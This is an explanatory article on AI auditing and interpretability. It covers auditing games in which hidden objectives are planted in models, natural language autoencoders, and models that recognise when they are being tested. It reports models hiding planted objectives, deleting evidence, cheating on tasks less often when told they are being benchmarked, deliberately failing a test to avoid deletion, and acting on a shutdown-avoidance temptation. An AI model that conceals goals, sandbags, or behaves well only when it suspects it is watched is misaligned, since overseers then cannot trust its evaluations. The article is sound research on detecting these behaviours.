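Explanations can also come from testing a model from outside, as LIME and SHAP do. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared such explanations with those the models gave themselves. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. A tool altered each passage and reran the model to find which parts most affected the answer. A template then turned the result into a statement that the model mainly relied on a certain sentence or word.

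A judge model, GPT-5-mini, read the passage, the first question and the model's answer, and predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to the judge's accuracy, from Hong and Roth:

| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
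| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Influential text, rewritten in fluent prose | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Model's reasons, written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Model's reasoning, written before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Naming the most influential sentence, found by varying the input, helped the judge much more than the reasons the model gave afterwards. The sentence had to be intact, because a single word gave the judge too little information and rewriting the evidence in better prose removed most of the benefit.

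The chain of thought helped most, but much of that help seems to have come from information about the passage. In one case, the judge predicted that a model would give 1890 as the founding date of an "Office of Eastern Medicine". After reading in the model's reasoning that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, the judge correctly changed its prediction to no answer. Anyone who read the passage carefully could have supplied that information.

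### Explaining mistakes that nobody planted

In these studies, researchers chose the questions and the changes. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) looked for strange behaviour in ordinary conversations and then used experiments to explain it. Its method has four steps.

1. They run a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users.
2. Another model reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour.
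3. An AI agent changes the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs each time.
4. A separate judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

Google's Gemma 3 27B was explaining a line of code that generates random numbers, `randomNum(10, 2)`. The code produces numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were called "max" and "min", and when the agent renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only one of 30 responses. The original names had misled the model, because the code adds "min" to a random number instead of using "max" as an upper limit.

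The researchers then gave observers a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would substantially change the behaviour. Explanations that models wrote without special training did not help any of the five observers, which ranged from a small open model to Claude Opus 4.8. This was true whether the model writing the explanations had 8 billion weights or 397 billion.

Tools that read Gemma's activations did not improve Opus 4.8's predictions either. Working only from the conversation, Opus scored 0.814 at predicting the effects of edits to Gemma's prompts, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the addition of one of three such tools, including a sparse autoencoder, it scored between 0.808 and 0.812. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant detail and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The researchers did not allow the tools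 to alter the prompt or the activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment whose result Opus had to predict. The finding therefore applies only to reading activations, and experiments that change them might do better.

### Training models to explain themselves

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded models for writing reasoning that let an observer predict their answers. In one version, they planted a cue in the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. The observer had to work out whether the model would have answered differently without the cue.

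Training raised scores by about 35 points on a measure that rewards both catching the cue's influence and avoiding false alarms. On one set of questions, the observer went from catching 12% of the cases in which the cue changed the answer to catching 87%. In one example, a user had eaten the last doughnut, knowing that their husband was saving it, and thought this was acceptable. The untrained model agreed without mentioning that it was deferring to the user. The trained model still agreed, but first wrote that the act was inconsiderate and that it was adjusting its response to match the user's opinion.

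The improvement was only about 2 points for general changes to questions, such as asking about the least of something instead of the most. On two of the four main sets of questions, even that came from the models' answers becoming easier to predict without the reasoning. Training on planted cues did not help with general changes, and it helped little with cues that argued against an answer.

Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the explanations from their experiments. The trained models' explanations helped weak observers predict behaviour but made strong observers less accurate. These explanations gave specific causes in confident language but were often wrong, and the strong observers already predicted well without them.

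Training worked much better when the same models had to answer yes or no to whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. They predicted the effects of new edits about as well as Opus 4.8, including in conversations from a different source. A model can therefore learn to judge a cause that someone else suggests without learning to name the right one itself. An applicant who suspects that their postcode counted against them could ask such a model about it, but one with no idea what went wrong would need a model that can name the cause.

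### Why the studies disagree

Mayne and colleagues found that every model's explanations helped on average, while Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit from untrained explanations. Observer strength cannot fully explain the difference, because even the weak observers in Karvonen and colleagues' study gained nothing.

A more likely reason is the type of behaviour the models had to explain, as Karvonen and colleagues also suggest. In the heart-disease task, the model only has to say which facts from a short list about the patient mattered. The August study selected behaviour that nobody would expect, in long prompts where almost any detail could be the cause. Research on human self-report shows a similar contrast between people who weighed the listed features of a home and shoppers who never noticed that an item's position affected their choice.

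Karvonen and colleagues found a close parallel to the stockings experiment. They asked a small model to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* all 30 times, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it only 4 times in 30.

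Hase and Potts' results are consistent with both studies. A planted cue is a single known influence that a model can learn to report, while the influences on an ordinary answer are more varied and harder to name. Methods that do well with planted cues may therefore do much worse in ordinary use.

### Understanding or shared habits

Language models learn from similar text and often make similar judgments, so a model acting as an observer may predict another's answer by working out its own. Subtracting the observer's accuracy without an explanation corrects for this, but not for the help it gets from any sensible discussion of the question, whoever wrote it.

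To measure that part, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. These borrowed explanations scored 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own. Roughly nine-tenths of the gain could therefore come from a model that had no information about the other except its answer. In Hong and Roth's June study, Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when the judge predicted Llama's answers and an average of 18.2 when the judge predicted the other two models' answers.

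The remaining advantage is small but appeared in all five model families that Mayne and colleagues compared. They take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks. Karvonen and colleagues tested for such knowledge by training two models on the same records of how one of them had behaved. The model that had produced the records predicted its own behaviour no better than the other did. The two studies used different tasks, so their results do not contradict each other, but any self-knowledge seems to contribute little to the predictions.

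In a harder test, Hase and Potts kept only general questions on which the observer and the model disagreed about the right answer, so the observer's own judgment would mislead it. On two sets of questions, the untrained model's reasoning raised the observer's accuracy by 1.5 points. After training, it raised accuracy by 2.4 points on one set and 3 on the other. These gains are small, but they are less likely to result from opinions the observer and the model share.

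### Must a faithful explanation help prediction?

Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model does with related inputs. This standard is reasonable for explanations people intend to use, but some faithful explanations would fail it. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model's weights, which determine its outputs exactly but hardly help a human reader predict them.

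An observer may also lack a fact that the prediction requires, so a wrong prediction does not show that the explanation is false. Suppose a model correctly explains that it decided a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing the two objects' weights. To predict whether it will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer also has to know the weight the model would give for the bill.

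Random variation also limits how well an explanation can predict behaviour. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question again, and argues that a single run should not settle whether an explanation is faithful. If a model answers "yes" 60% of the time, even a perfect account of how it works cannot predict each answer reliably. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect by imagining an observer who always knew the model's most common answer. This observer would score 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for the real observers, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

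An unfaithful explanation can also lead to correct predictions. Someone who believes that Haiku adds numbers by carrying the 1 would correctly predict its answer to 36 + 59, even though Haiku doesn't add that way. A high score is therefore good evidence that an explanation helps predict behaviour under the kinds of changes tested, but weaker evidence that it describes how the model works.

### What the score adds to a list of tests

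Someone who can run a model can learn the effect of a particular edit by making it and observing the output, without an explanation, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge. For the inputs tested, a list of such results is more reliable than any explanation, but it does not cover untested inputs.

In the random-number example, Gemma misstated the range about 87% of the time when the parameters were called "max" and "min", 57% with "upper" and "lower", 20% with "range" and "offset", and 3% with "a" and "b". The explanation that the error comes from names suggesting limits predicts that it will also be frequent with "highest" and "lowest", which are not among these four pairs. Counterfactual simulatability measures whether an observer can work out predictions like this from the explanation, and how often they come true.

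The score is still an average over changes to the input that someone chose. GPT-5.2's stated principle of not taking active measures could have passed many tests if nobody had swapped the men and the women.

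## Finding a planted objective with and without inside access

A self-explanation helps only if somebody has noticed a behaviour and asked about it. Auditors of a new model often have to find out whether anything is wrong with it. To measure how well auditors can do this, researchers run auditing games, in which they train a fault into a model and challenge others to find it.

### An objective the model would not admit

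The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), who planted an objective concerning reward models. A reward model is a second network that scores a language model's responses during training, and the language model learns to produce responses that score well. If the scores are biased, towards long answers for example, the language model can learn the bias too.

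Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used a version of the game built on Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose training they describe in two stages. The model first learned from invented documents about a nonexistent University of Oxford paper, which supposedly listed 52 biases shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as higher scores for recipes that include chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as lower scores for advice to see a doctor. The second stage trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this. The model ended up with dozens of odd habits and one underlying objective, which was to do whatever it believed reward models score highly.

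Knowing the objective is more useful than having a list of the habits, because it lets an auditor predict habits nobody has seen yet. An auditor who discovered the objective would expect the model to act on the other five biases too.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing what objective Marks and colleagues had planted in it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. This shows that people can find an objective that a model has learned to hide, but four teams are too few to establish how often they would. If the teams' results were independent, three successes out of four would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. Auditors also differ in skill and cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer, so the result cannot show how much each tool contributed.

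### AI agents play the same game

AI agents can repeat a challenge without remembering the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent the same challenge, letting it talk to the model, search the training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time. Agents tended to get stuck on their early ideas, so the researchers ran many at once and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers had used this challenge to develop the agents, so the rates may not carry over to other models.

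Bricken and colleagues found that both the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning. These two kinds of evidence overlapped. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the documents about the invented paper, but failed with one trained on text without those documents. The autoencoder may therefore have been little more than a complicated way to search the training data.

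The agents' success therefore depended heavily on the data, and less on reading activations than it first appears. This is a problem for auditors because, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out, the data responsible for a real fault might be extremely rare, or there might be no specific data to find.

### Turning activations into sentences

The method in that article, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe in full, is meant to read the objective from the model's activations without using the training data. The method, called a natural language autoencoder, works like a sparse autoencoder but uses ordinary text instead of a list of features. It uses two modified copies of the model under study.

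1. The researchers run the original model on some text and record its activations at one layer and one token. Call this list of numbers *h*.
2. One copy, the verbaliser, receives *h* in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The other copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a new list of numbers, *ĥ*.
4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbaliser learns by trial and error, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

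For example, if *h* is (0.6, 0.8) and *ĥ* is (0.8, 0.6), the squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. To make errors easier to interpret, the researchers compare them with the error from always guessing the average activation. If the error from guessing were 0.4, the autoencoder would explain 1 − 0.08/0.4 = 80% of the variation. The actual autoencoders explained 60% to 80%.

Training from scratch produced nonsense because the verbaliser had never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and guess what a model would be processing at the end of each one. They trained both copies on these guesses before the main training. The verbaliser's descriptions kept the style of the guesses, with short paragraphs under topic headings.

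The researchers also tested whether editing a description would change the model's output. They returned to the couplet in which "grab it" rhymes with "rabbit", this time with Claude Opus 4.6. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words throughout a description, then rebuilt the activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activations at the line break. This worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". The description had evidently captured something that affected the rhyme, but not the model's whole plan.

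### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

The training rewards descriptions that the reconstructor can use, whether or not they are true. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "cat" for every activation that represents a car, and vice versa. The reconstructor could learn the swap and rebuild the activations perfectly, but a person reading the descriptions would be wrong every time.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the information is not hidden in the exact wording. But this test would not detect the swap of cats and cars, because the swap survives translation.

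*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested the problem on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers trained one autoencoder normally and a second whose first stage of training used false statements Claude had written about each passage. The normal autoencoder explained 70% of the variation and the second explained 68%, but a judge model rated 99.3% of the second one's claims about the text as implausible.

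One likely reason is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly. An autoencoder trained to describe only the end of each passage explained 67% of the variation, so the rest of the description can be almost entirely wrong without changing the score much.

The normal autoencoder was not reliable either. The share of its claims that the judge rated plausible fell from 21% to 7.6% during the main training. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 did much better, although it explained less of the variation (61%). *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives its accuracy as 64% for claims about the theme of a text, 28% for claims about particular people or things, and 24% for details. A reader can check these claims against the text, but not claims about what the model was planning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims repeated across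 several tokens are more often true. They recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses and testing those by other means.

### What the descriptions added to the audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the auditing game, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. They trained a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on general text that did not include the Oxford documents. To win, the auditor had to establish that the model had learned that its habits exploited known errors in reward models.

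Anthropic reports that auditors without access to the training data found the planted objective 12% to 15% of the time when they had the natural language autoencoder, and less than 3% of the time without the autoencoder, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations, and found the habit labelled there as a known bias of reward models.

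However, the verbaliser might not have read this from the activations, because it began as a copy of the audited model and already had the model's knowledge of the invented paper in its weights. Its descriptions may partly reflect that knowledge rather than what the model was computing when it wrote the recipe. An auditor can use either kind of evidence to find out what the model has learned, but needs evidence of what the model was computing to explain a particular output.

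Auditors who could search only the data from the first stage of training often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Search alone worked well for them, and the autoencoder added nothing. Auditors who could search all the training data did worse, because they expected the cause to be in the later stages and looked mainly there. The autoencoder did raise their success rate.

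The autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that auditors found. It mainly helped them connect the habits to their common cause. These results give little reason to prefer inside access to conversation for listing what a model does wrong. Inside access did help auditors find out why the model behaved that way, but auditors without training data still failed at least 85% of the time.

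They also had some help from earlier research, which had located a feature for reward-model bias just before the middle of the model. Autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through yielded features related to particular biases but not to reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to read.

### A comparison across 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues compared auditing tools on many more models. They planted 14 behaviours in an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, including flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. They planted each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker and a stronger method. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

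Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, or 896 times per set. After each investigation it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and one correct guess counted as a success. The table shows the overall results that Sheshadri and colleagues report for individual tools:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
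| Model continues raw text, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Model continues an answer that someone else began, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Records of automated test conversations | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Activations pushed towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

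The three best tools use only inputs and outputs, although they need more control over the input than a chat window gives. The researchers also tested four other white-box tools, including sparse autoencoders and models trained to answer questions about activations. White-box tools helped most with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. For these models, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone and 86.6% for continuing raw text. With the stronger training, the white-box tools did slightly worse than chat on average.

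Barez, Wu and colleagues argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that behaviour-based safety measures are not robust to sophisticated failures such as deception. These results complicate that argument, because the models were hiding something and black-box tools found it more often. But the results do not show that behaviour is always the better evidence. The same three black-box techniques did no better than chat when the agent had to write the prompts itself, so much of the gain came from the helper model.

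Some of the white-box tools' poor results also come from the way Haiku 4.5 used them. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but Haiku responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Pushing activations towards honesty often made models confess to faults they did not have, and Haiku followed these false leads. A more capable investigator might get more from the same tools.

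The best tool also depended on the behaviour. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In the version that was easiest to audit, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with a model that answers questions about activations. It succeeded 15 times with each of two of the black-box tools.

No white-box tool helped with the model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Most of these tools read activations from 50 general prompts, which probably contained no sign that the user was an Anthropic researcher. Reading activations, like testing outputs, therefore reveals little about a behaviour that the chosen inputs do not trigger. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, it wrote as users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model responded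 to users from different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 on another.

Those invented users reflected the data used to plant the behaviour, which was documents in the first version and example conversations in the second. Similarly, raw text worked best on models that had learned from documents. Black-box tools can therefore recover traces of the training data, and that data was also the most useful evidence in the original game.

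In other studies, inside access worked better. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an audit by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which black-box access was not enough to identify models trained to do badly on tests on purpose. They also cite Minder and colleagues (2025), whose agent compared a model's activations before and after extra training and identified the subject of that training significantly more accurately than agents that only prompted the model. Shone and Dunlap made a similar comparison neuron by neuron, which also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Both comparisons require a copy of the model from before the extra training, which an outside auditor may not have.

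### Planted faults and ordinary ones

Researchers plant faults so that they know what there is to find and can count how often auditors find it. With an ordinary model, nobody knows how many faults the auditors missed. But planted faults may be unusually easy to find. The extra training is brief and concerns a single subject, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that it changes a small, readable part of the model's activations. A fault that developed gradually during ordinary training might be spread more widely across the activations.

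The training method greatly affected success rates, even among planted faults. Averaged across tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. In the hardest group, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Success rates that vary this much between two ways of planting the same behaviours are a poor guide to the rate for faults that nobody planted.

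Planted faults can also be harder to find than ordinary ones, because researchers train the models to deny them, whereas a model with an ordinary fault may have had no such training. Before they were trained to deny their faults, many of the models in *AuditBench* readily disclosed them when asked.

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language to a prompt written entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of the model's activations mentioned the language long before the reply began, as if the model had decided that the user was not a native English speaker. The model replied in Russian to one prompt that mentioned vodka, and still did so when the researchers changed vodka to champagne. They suspected that some training examples had a prompt translated into English but a response left in the original language, and they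 later found such examples. The fault was not planted, but it resembled a planted one because it could be traced to particular data.

The other fault appeared when researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned a different number. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. Researchers could explain this fault by how the model handled the two conflicting answers, without finding an incriminating document.

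In both cases, somebody had already noticed the behaviour before looking inside. Conversation can also be enough to discover faults. One of Bricken and colleagues' agents, which holds hundreds of conversations at once, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, although a person had to review many transcripts to pick them out. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person and an AI agent examined five models, identified the three that had learned to sabotage Anthropic, and did not flag the two harmless ones.

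Those three models had not learned to conceal the sabotage. The models in *AuditBench* had learned not to admit their behaviour, but they still showed it in the right situation, so black-box tools could find it. Bad behaviour would be much harder to find in a model that behaved well whenever it suspected an audit.

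## Models that recognise tests, and the limits of sampling

A model can pass every test and still fail in use, because testers can try only some of the inputs it will receive. If the tests are a fair sample of real use, testers can use simple statistics to estimate an upper limit on how often the model could be failing. But recent models often recognise tests, and if they behave differently when they do, the sample is no longer fair.

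### What a clean record can show

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of its inputs, and testers pick *n* inputs at random. Each test has a chance of 1 − *p* of going well, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers can rule out any failure rate that would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

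Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* independent tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence.

For example, a model that passes 3,000 tests may still fail once in every 1,000 uses. If people use it ten million times a day, it could still fail up to about 10,000 times a day. Lowering that limit to one failure a day would take 30 million tests without a failure. The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but the tests cannot establish that. A limit of one in 1,000 may be good enough for spelling mistakes, but not for giving out instructions for making a weapon.

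The tests also have to be independent, and those in large test suites often aren't. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report published with the model in 2025, describes about 52,000 prompts that tempted the model to do harm, such as blackmailing an executive to avoid being shut down. Sonnet 4.5 took deceptive actions twice in the half of the runs without extended reasoning, and never in the half with it. For the roughly 26,000 runs with extended reasoning, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one in 8,700 on the rate of deceptive actions, but only if the runs are independent.

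However, Simon Willison quotes the system card for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which describes the suite as many similar variants of three core scenarios. If a model responds the same way to every variant of a scenario, 26,000 runs provide little more evidence than three tests. After three tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 63%.

### More prompts than anyone could run

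The rule of three does not depend on how many inputs are possible, just as an opinion poll's accuracy depends on how many people answer and hardly at all on the country's population. This is why sampling can be useful even for a language model. But the rule only puts an upper bound on the average failure rate, and cannot be used to tell whether a particular untested input will fail.

A language model has too many possible prompts to test them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible prompts of 20 tokens, which is roughly one sentence. A computer that had tried a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10²⁶ of them. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but even if only one in 10⁵⁰ made sense, about 10⁴⁴ would remain. The addition network, by comparison, has 12,769 possible inputs.

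Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains one particular phrase of five tokens. There are about 3 × 10²³ such phrases, so ordinary users might never type the right one. The failure rate in normal use would be practically zero, and a record showing no failures there would be accurate. Yet someone who knew the phrase could make the model misbehave every time. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant behaviour in a model that no feasible number of queries would reveal.

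Testers can get more out of a sample by making rare behaviour more common. Anthropic used a method from Goodfire that compares a new model with an older one. Before a model produces a token, it gives every candidate a score, and each extra point makes a token about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. The method changes the scores to

new score + α × (new score − old score),

where α sets the strength. With α = 1, if a token's score rose by 2 points between the two versions, the method adds 2 more. The token becomes about seven times as likely relative to tokens whose scores did not change. A response with a one-in-1,000 chance that depended on this token would then appear about seven times in 1,000 runs.

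This requires the scores from both versions, which ordinary black-box access doesn't provide. It also doesn't help find a fault that both versions share equally. Anthropic applied the method to Claude Sonnet 4 and its successor, Sonnet 4.5, using scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave. The amplified model generated statements that the situation was a test more often, and often earlier.

### How often Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests

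Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is probably being tested. Anthropic notes that car crash tests do not have this problem, since a car does not behave differently when engineers are about to crash it.

Two outside organisations also tested Sonnet 4.5 before its release. They were the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which is a government body, and Apollo Research, a nonprofit. The table shows how often the model mentioned being tested in different sets of tests, from the system card:

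| Tests | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Earlier Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scenarios about financial crimes | 10% | not given |
| Anthropic's automated audits | about 13% | lower |
| UK AISI's scenarios | 16.6% | 3.5% (Sonnet 4), 1.6% (Opus 4.1) |
| Apollo's tests of honesty and deception | 58% | 22% (Opus 4.1) |
| 100 scenarios with a temptation to misbehave | over 80% | lower |
| 50 scenarios about sabotaging research | 100% | not given |

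The rates vary so much mainly because some of the tests were much less realistic than others. In one audit, another model played a user who stated a strong political opinion, then switched to the opposite view whenever Sonnet 4.5 raised a complication. After the third switch, Sonnet 4.5 replied that people don't change their minds like this and that it thought the user was testing it. Most people would have been suspicious too. Anthropic used a filter in its audits to remove some of the least plausible messages, and the scores for evaluation awareness were about 25% higher without it.

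Some of the model's reasons for suspicion were poor. In another scenario, it flagged its ability to edit configuration files as a warning sign, though such access is fairly common in real use.

When UK AISI asked Sonnet 4.5 directly whether a situation was a test or real use, it did about as well as earlier models. But it more often raised the possibility of a test without being asked. Earlier models may therefore have recognised many tests without mentioning it, which would cast doubt on their good results as well.

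If a model behaves well in every test it recognises, whatever it does in real use, those tests are no evidence of how it behaves in real use. If it recognises 90% of 3,000 tests, only the other 300 are informative, and the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of one in 100 instead of one in 1,000. Ten million uses a day could include 100,000 failures. This is the worst case, because a model that recognises a test may still behave as it would anywhere else. Anthropic's researchers examined Sonnet 4.5's internals to find out how much recognising a test changed its behaviour.

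### Suppressing the recognition

The main experiment used the table's 100 scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave. Sonnet 4.5 normally took no harmful action in any of them.

1. The researchers chose 14 directions in the model's activations that seemed related to tests. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts, for example one stating that the assistant was undergoing testing and one stating that it was having a conversation. The difference between the activations for the two prompts gave the direction.
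2. They ran the scenarios again for each direction, pushing the activations the opposite way at every token.
3. For comparison, they did the same with ten features chosen at random.

Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests significantly less often, and suppressing some of them also led it to take harmful actions. These rose from none to 8% or 9% of scenarios with the most effective directions, but stayed between zero and 5% with most of the others. The random features reduced the mentions less and produced no harmful actions, so the effect did not come simply from disturbing the model.

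In one scenario, the model played a company's assistant that had leaked confidential material and could delete the evidence during a maintenance period. It normally refused and did not mention a test. When the researchers suppressed the direction that distinguishes a test from a conversation, the model deleted the evidence. This suggests that the model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and that recognising a test can affect its behaviour.

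By the rule of three, finding no failures in 100 scenarios is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%. Suppression using the most effective directions raised Sonnet 4.5's rate well above 3%, although these were the highest of 14 results and so may partly reflect luck. Even then, Sonnet 4.5 did no worse than Sonnet 4, which took harmful actions in about 11% of the scenarios without suppression.

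The results also depended on the type of test. In the 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, suppression raised the rate from zero to only a few per cent (one or a few scenarios), compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. In the financial crime scenarios, the rate stayed at zero despite suppression. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to suppression, and with some directions suppressed it did worse than Sonnet 4.

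Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests, but there are other possible explanations. Suppression may have made the model reason less carefully, since it deleted the files without discussing whether to do so. The directions may also contain information about both ethics and tests, although the paired prompts did not mention good or bad behaviour. The experiments still showed that part of the clean record may not carry over to situations the model takes to be real, which the record alone could not reveal.

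Apollo found a similar pattern without changing any activations. In its tests, Sonnet 4.5 deceived strategically in 0% of cases, compared with up to 12% for other models. But in at least some tests, the model was more likely to be honest when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test. Apollo could not rule out that such suspicion partly explained the 0% rate.

### What newer models do

Anthropic withheld the full results of the blackmail suite for Haiku 4.5 because the model's outputs had so often described the scenarios as tests. Anthropic reported that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5, a later model, seemed to largely distinguish tests from real use, though with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

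Claude Mythos 5.2 was released in November 2026. For its system card, an investigator with interpretability tools examined each audit transcript, and a judge scored the evidence of evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the tools linked the awareness to a particular choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The share of transcripts with any awareness may be higher, because scores of 2 to 5 include cases where the model recognised the test but the tools did not link this to anything it did.

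As cheema points out, the system card hardly estimates how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. A model that suspects a test might refuse to delete evidence it would otherwise have deleted, or it might refuse as it would have anyway and add a remark about the test. Both cases could count towards the 43%, but only the first would make the results misleading.

Varying the input is one direct way to measure the effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that added one line to a task on which Claude models often cheat. The line told the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

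peralice calls the results very tentative. They come from a single task, and the added line may also have told the model that someone would check its work. Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test without the line too, in which case the experiment measures the effect of being told, not the full difference between a test and real use. But it did not require access to the model's activations, so outsiders can repeat it on many other tasks.

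Recognising a test can sometimes make a model look worse. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a chemistry test containing a hidden note that models with high scores would be deleted. OpenAI's o3 worked out the right answers and then deliberately failed. Tests can therefore underestimate dangerous abilities. A model can also wrongly believe that it is being tested. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 attacked real people after concluding, on invalid grounds, that they were simulated.

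Researchers disagree about how much staged tests can still show. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists this as one of the main disagreements among the 25 experts interviewed for it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

### Tests taken from real use

The most obvious remedy is to make tests look like ordinary work by taking real conversations and tasks, removing private details and running a new model on them. This makes it much safer to assume that the tests resemble real use, and it removes many of the clues that showed the users and companies were invented.

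But ordinary use contains few serious temptations. Suppose only one conversation in a million gives a model a real opportunity to sabotage its developer. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would then have a 0.3% chance of including even one of these. Testers can add a temptation to a real conversation, but that brings back detail that can look staged.

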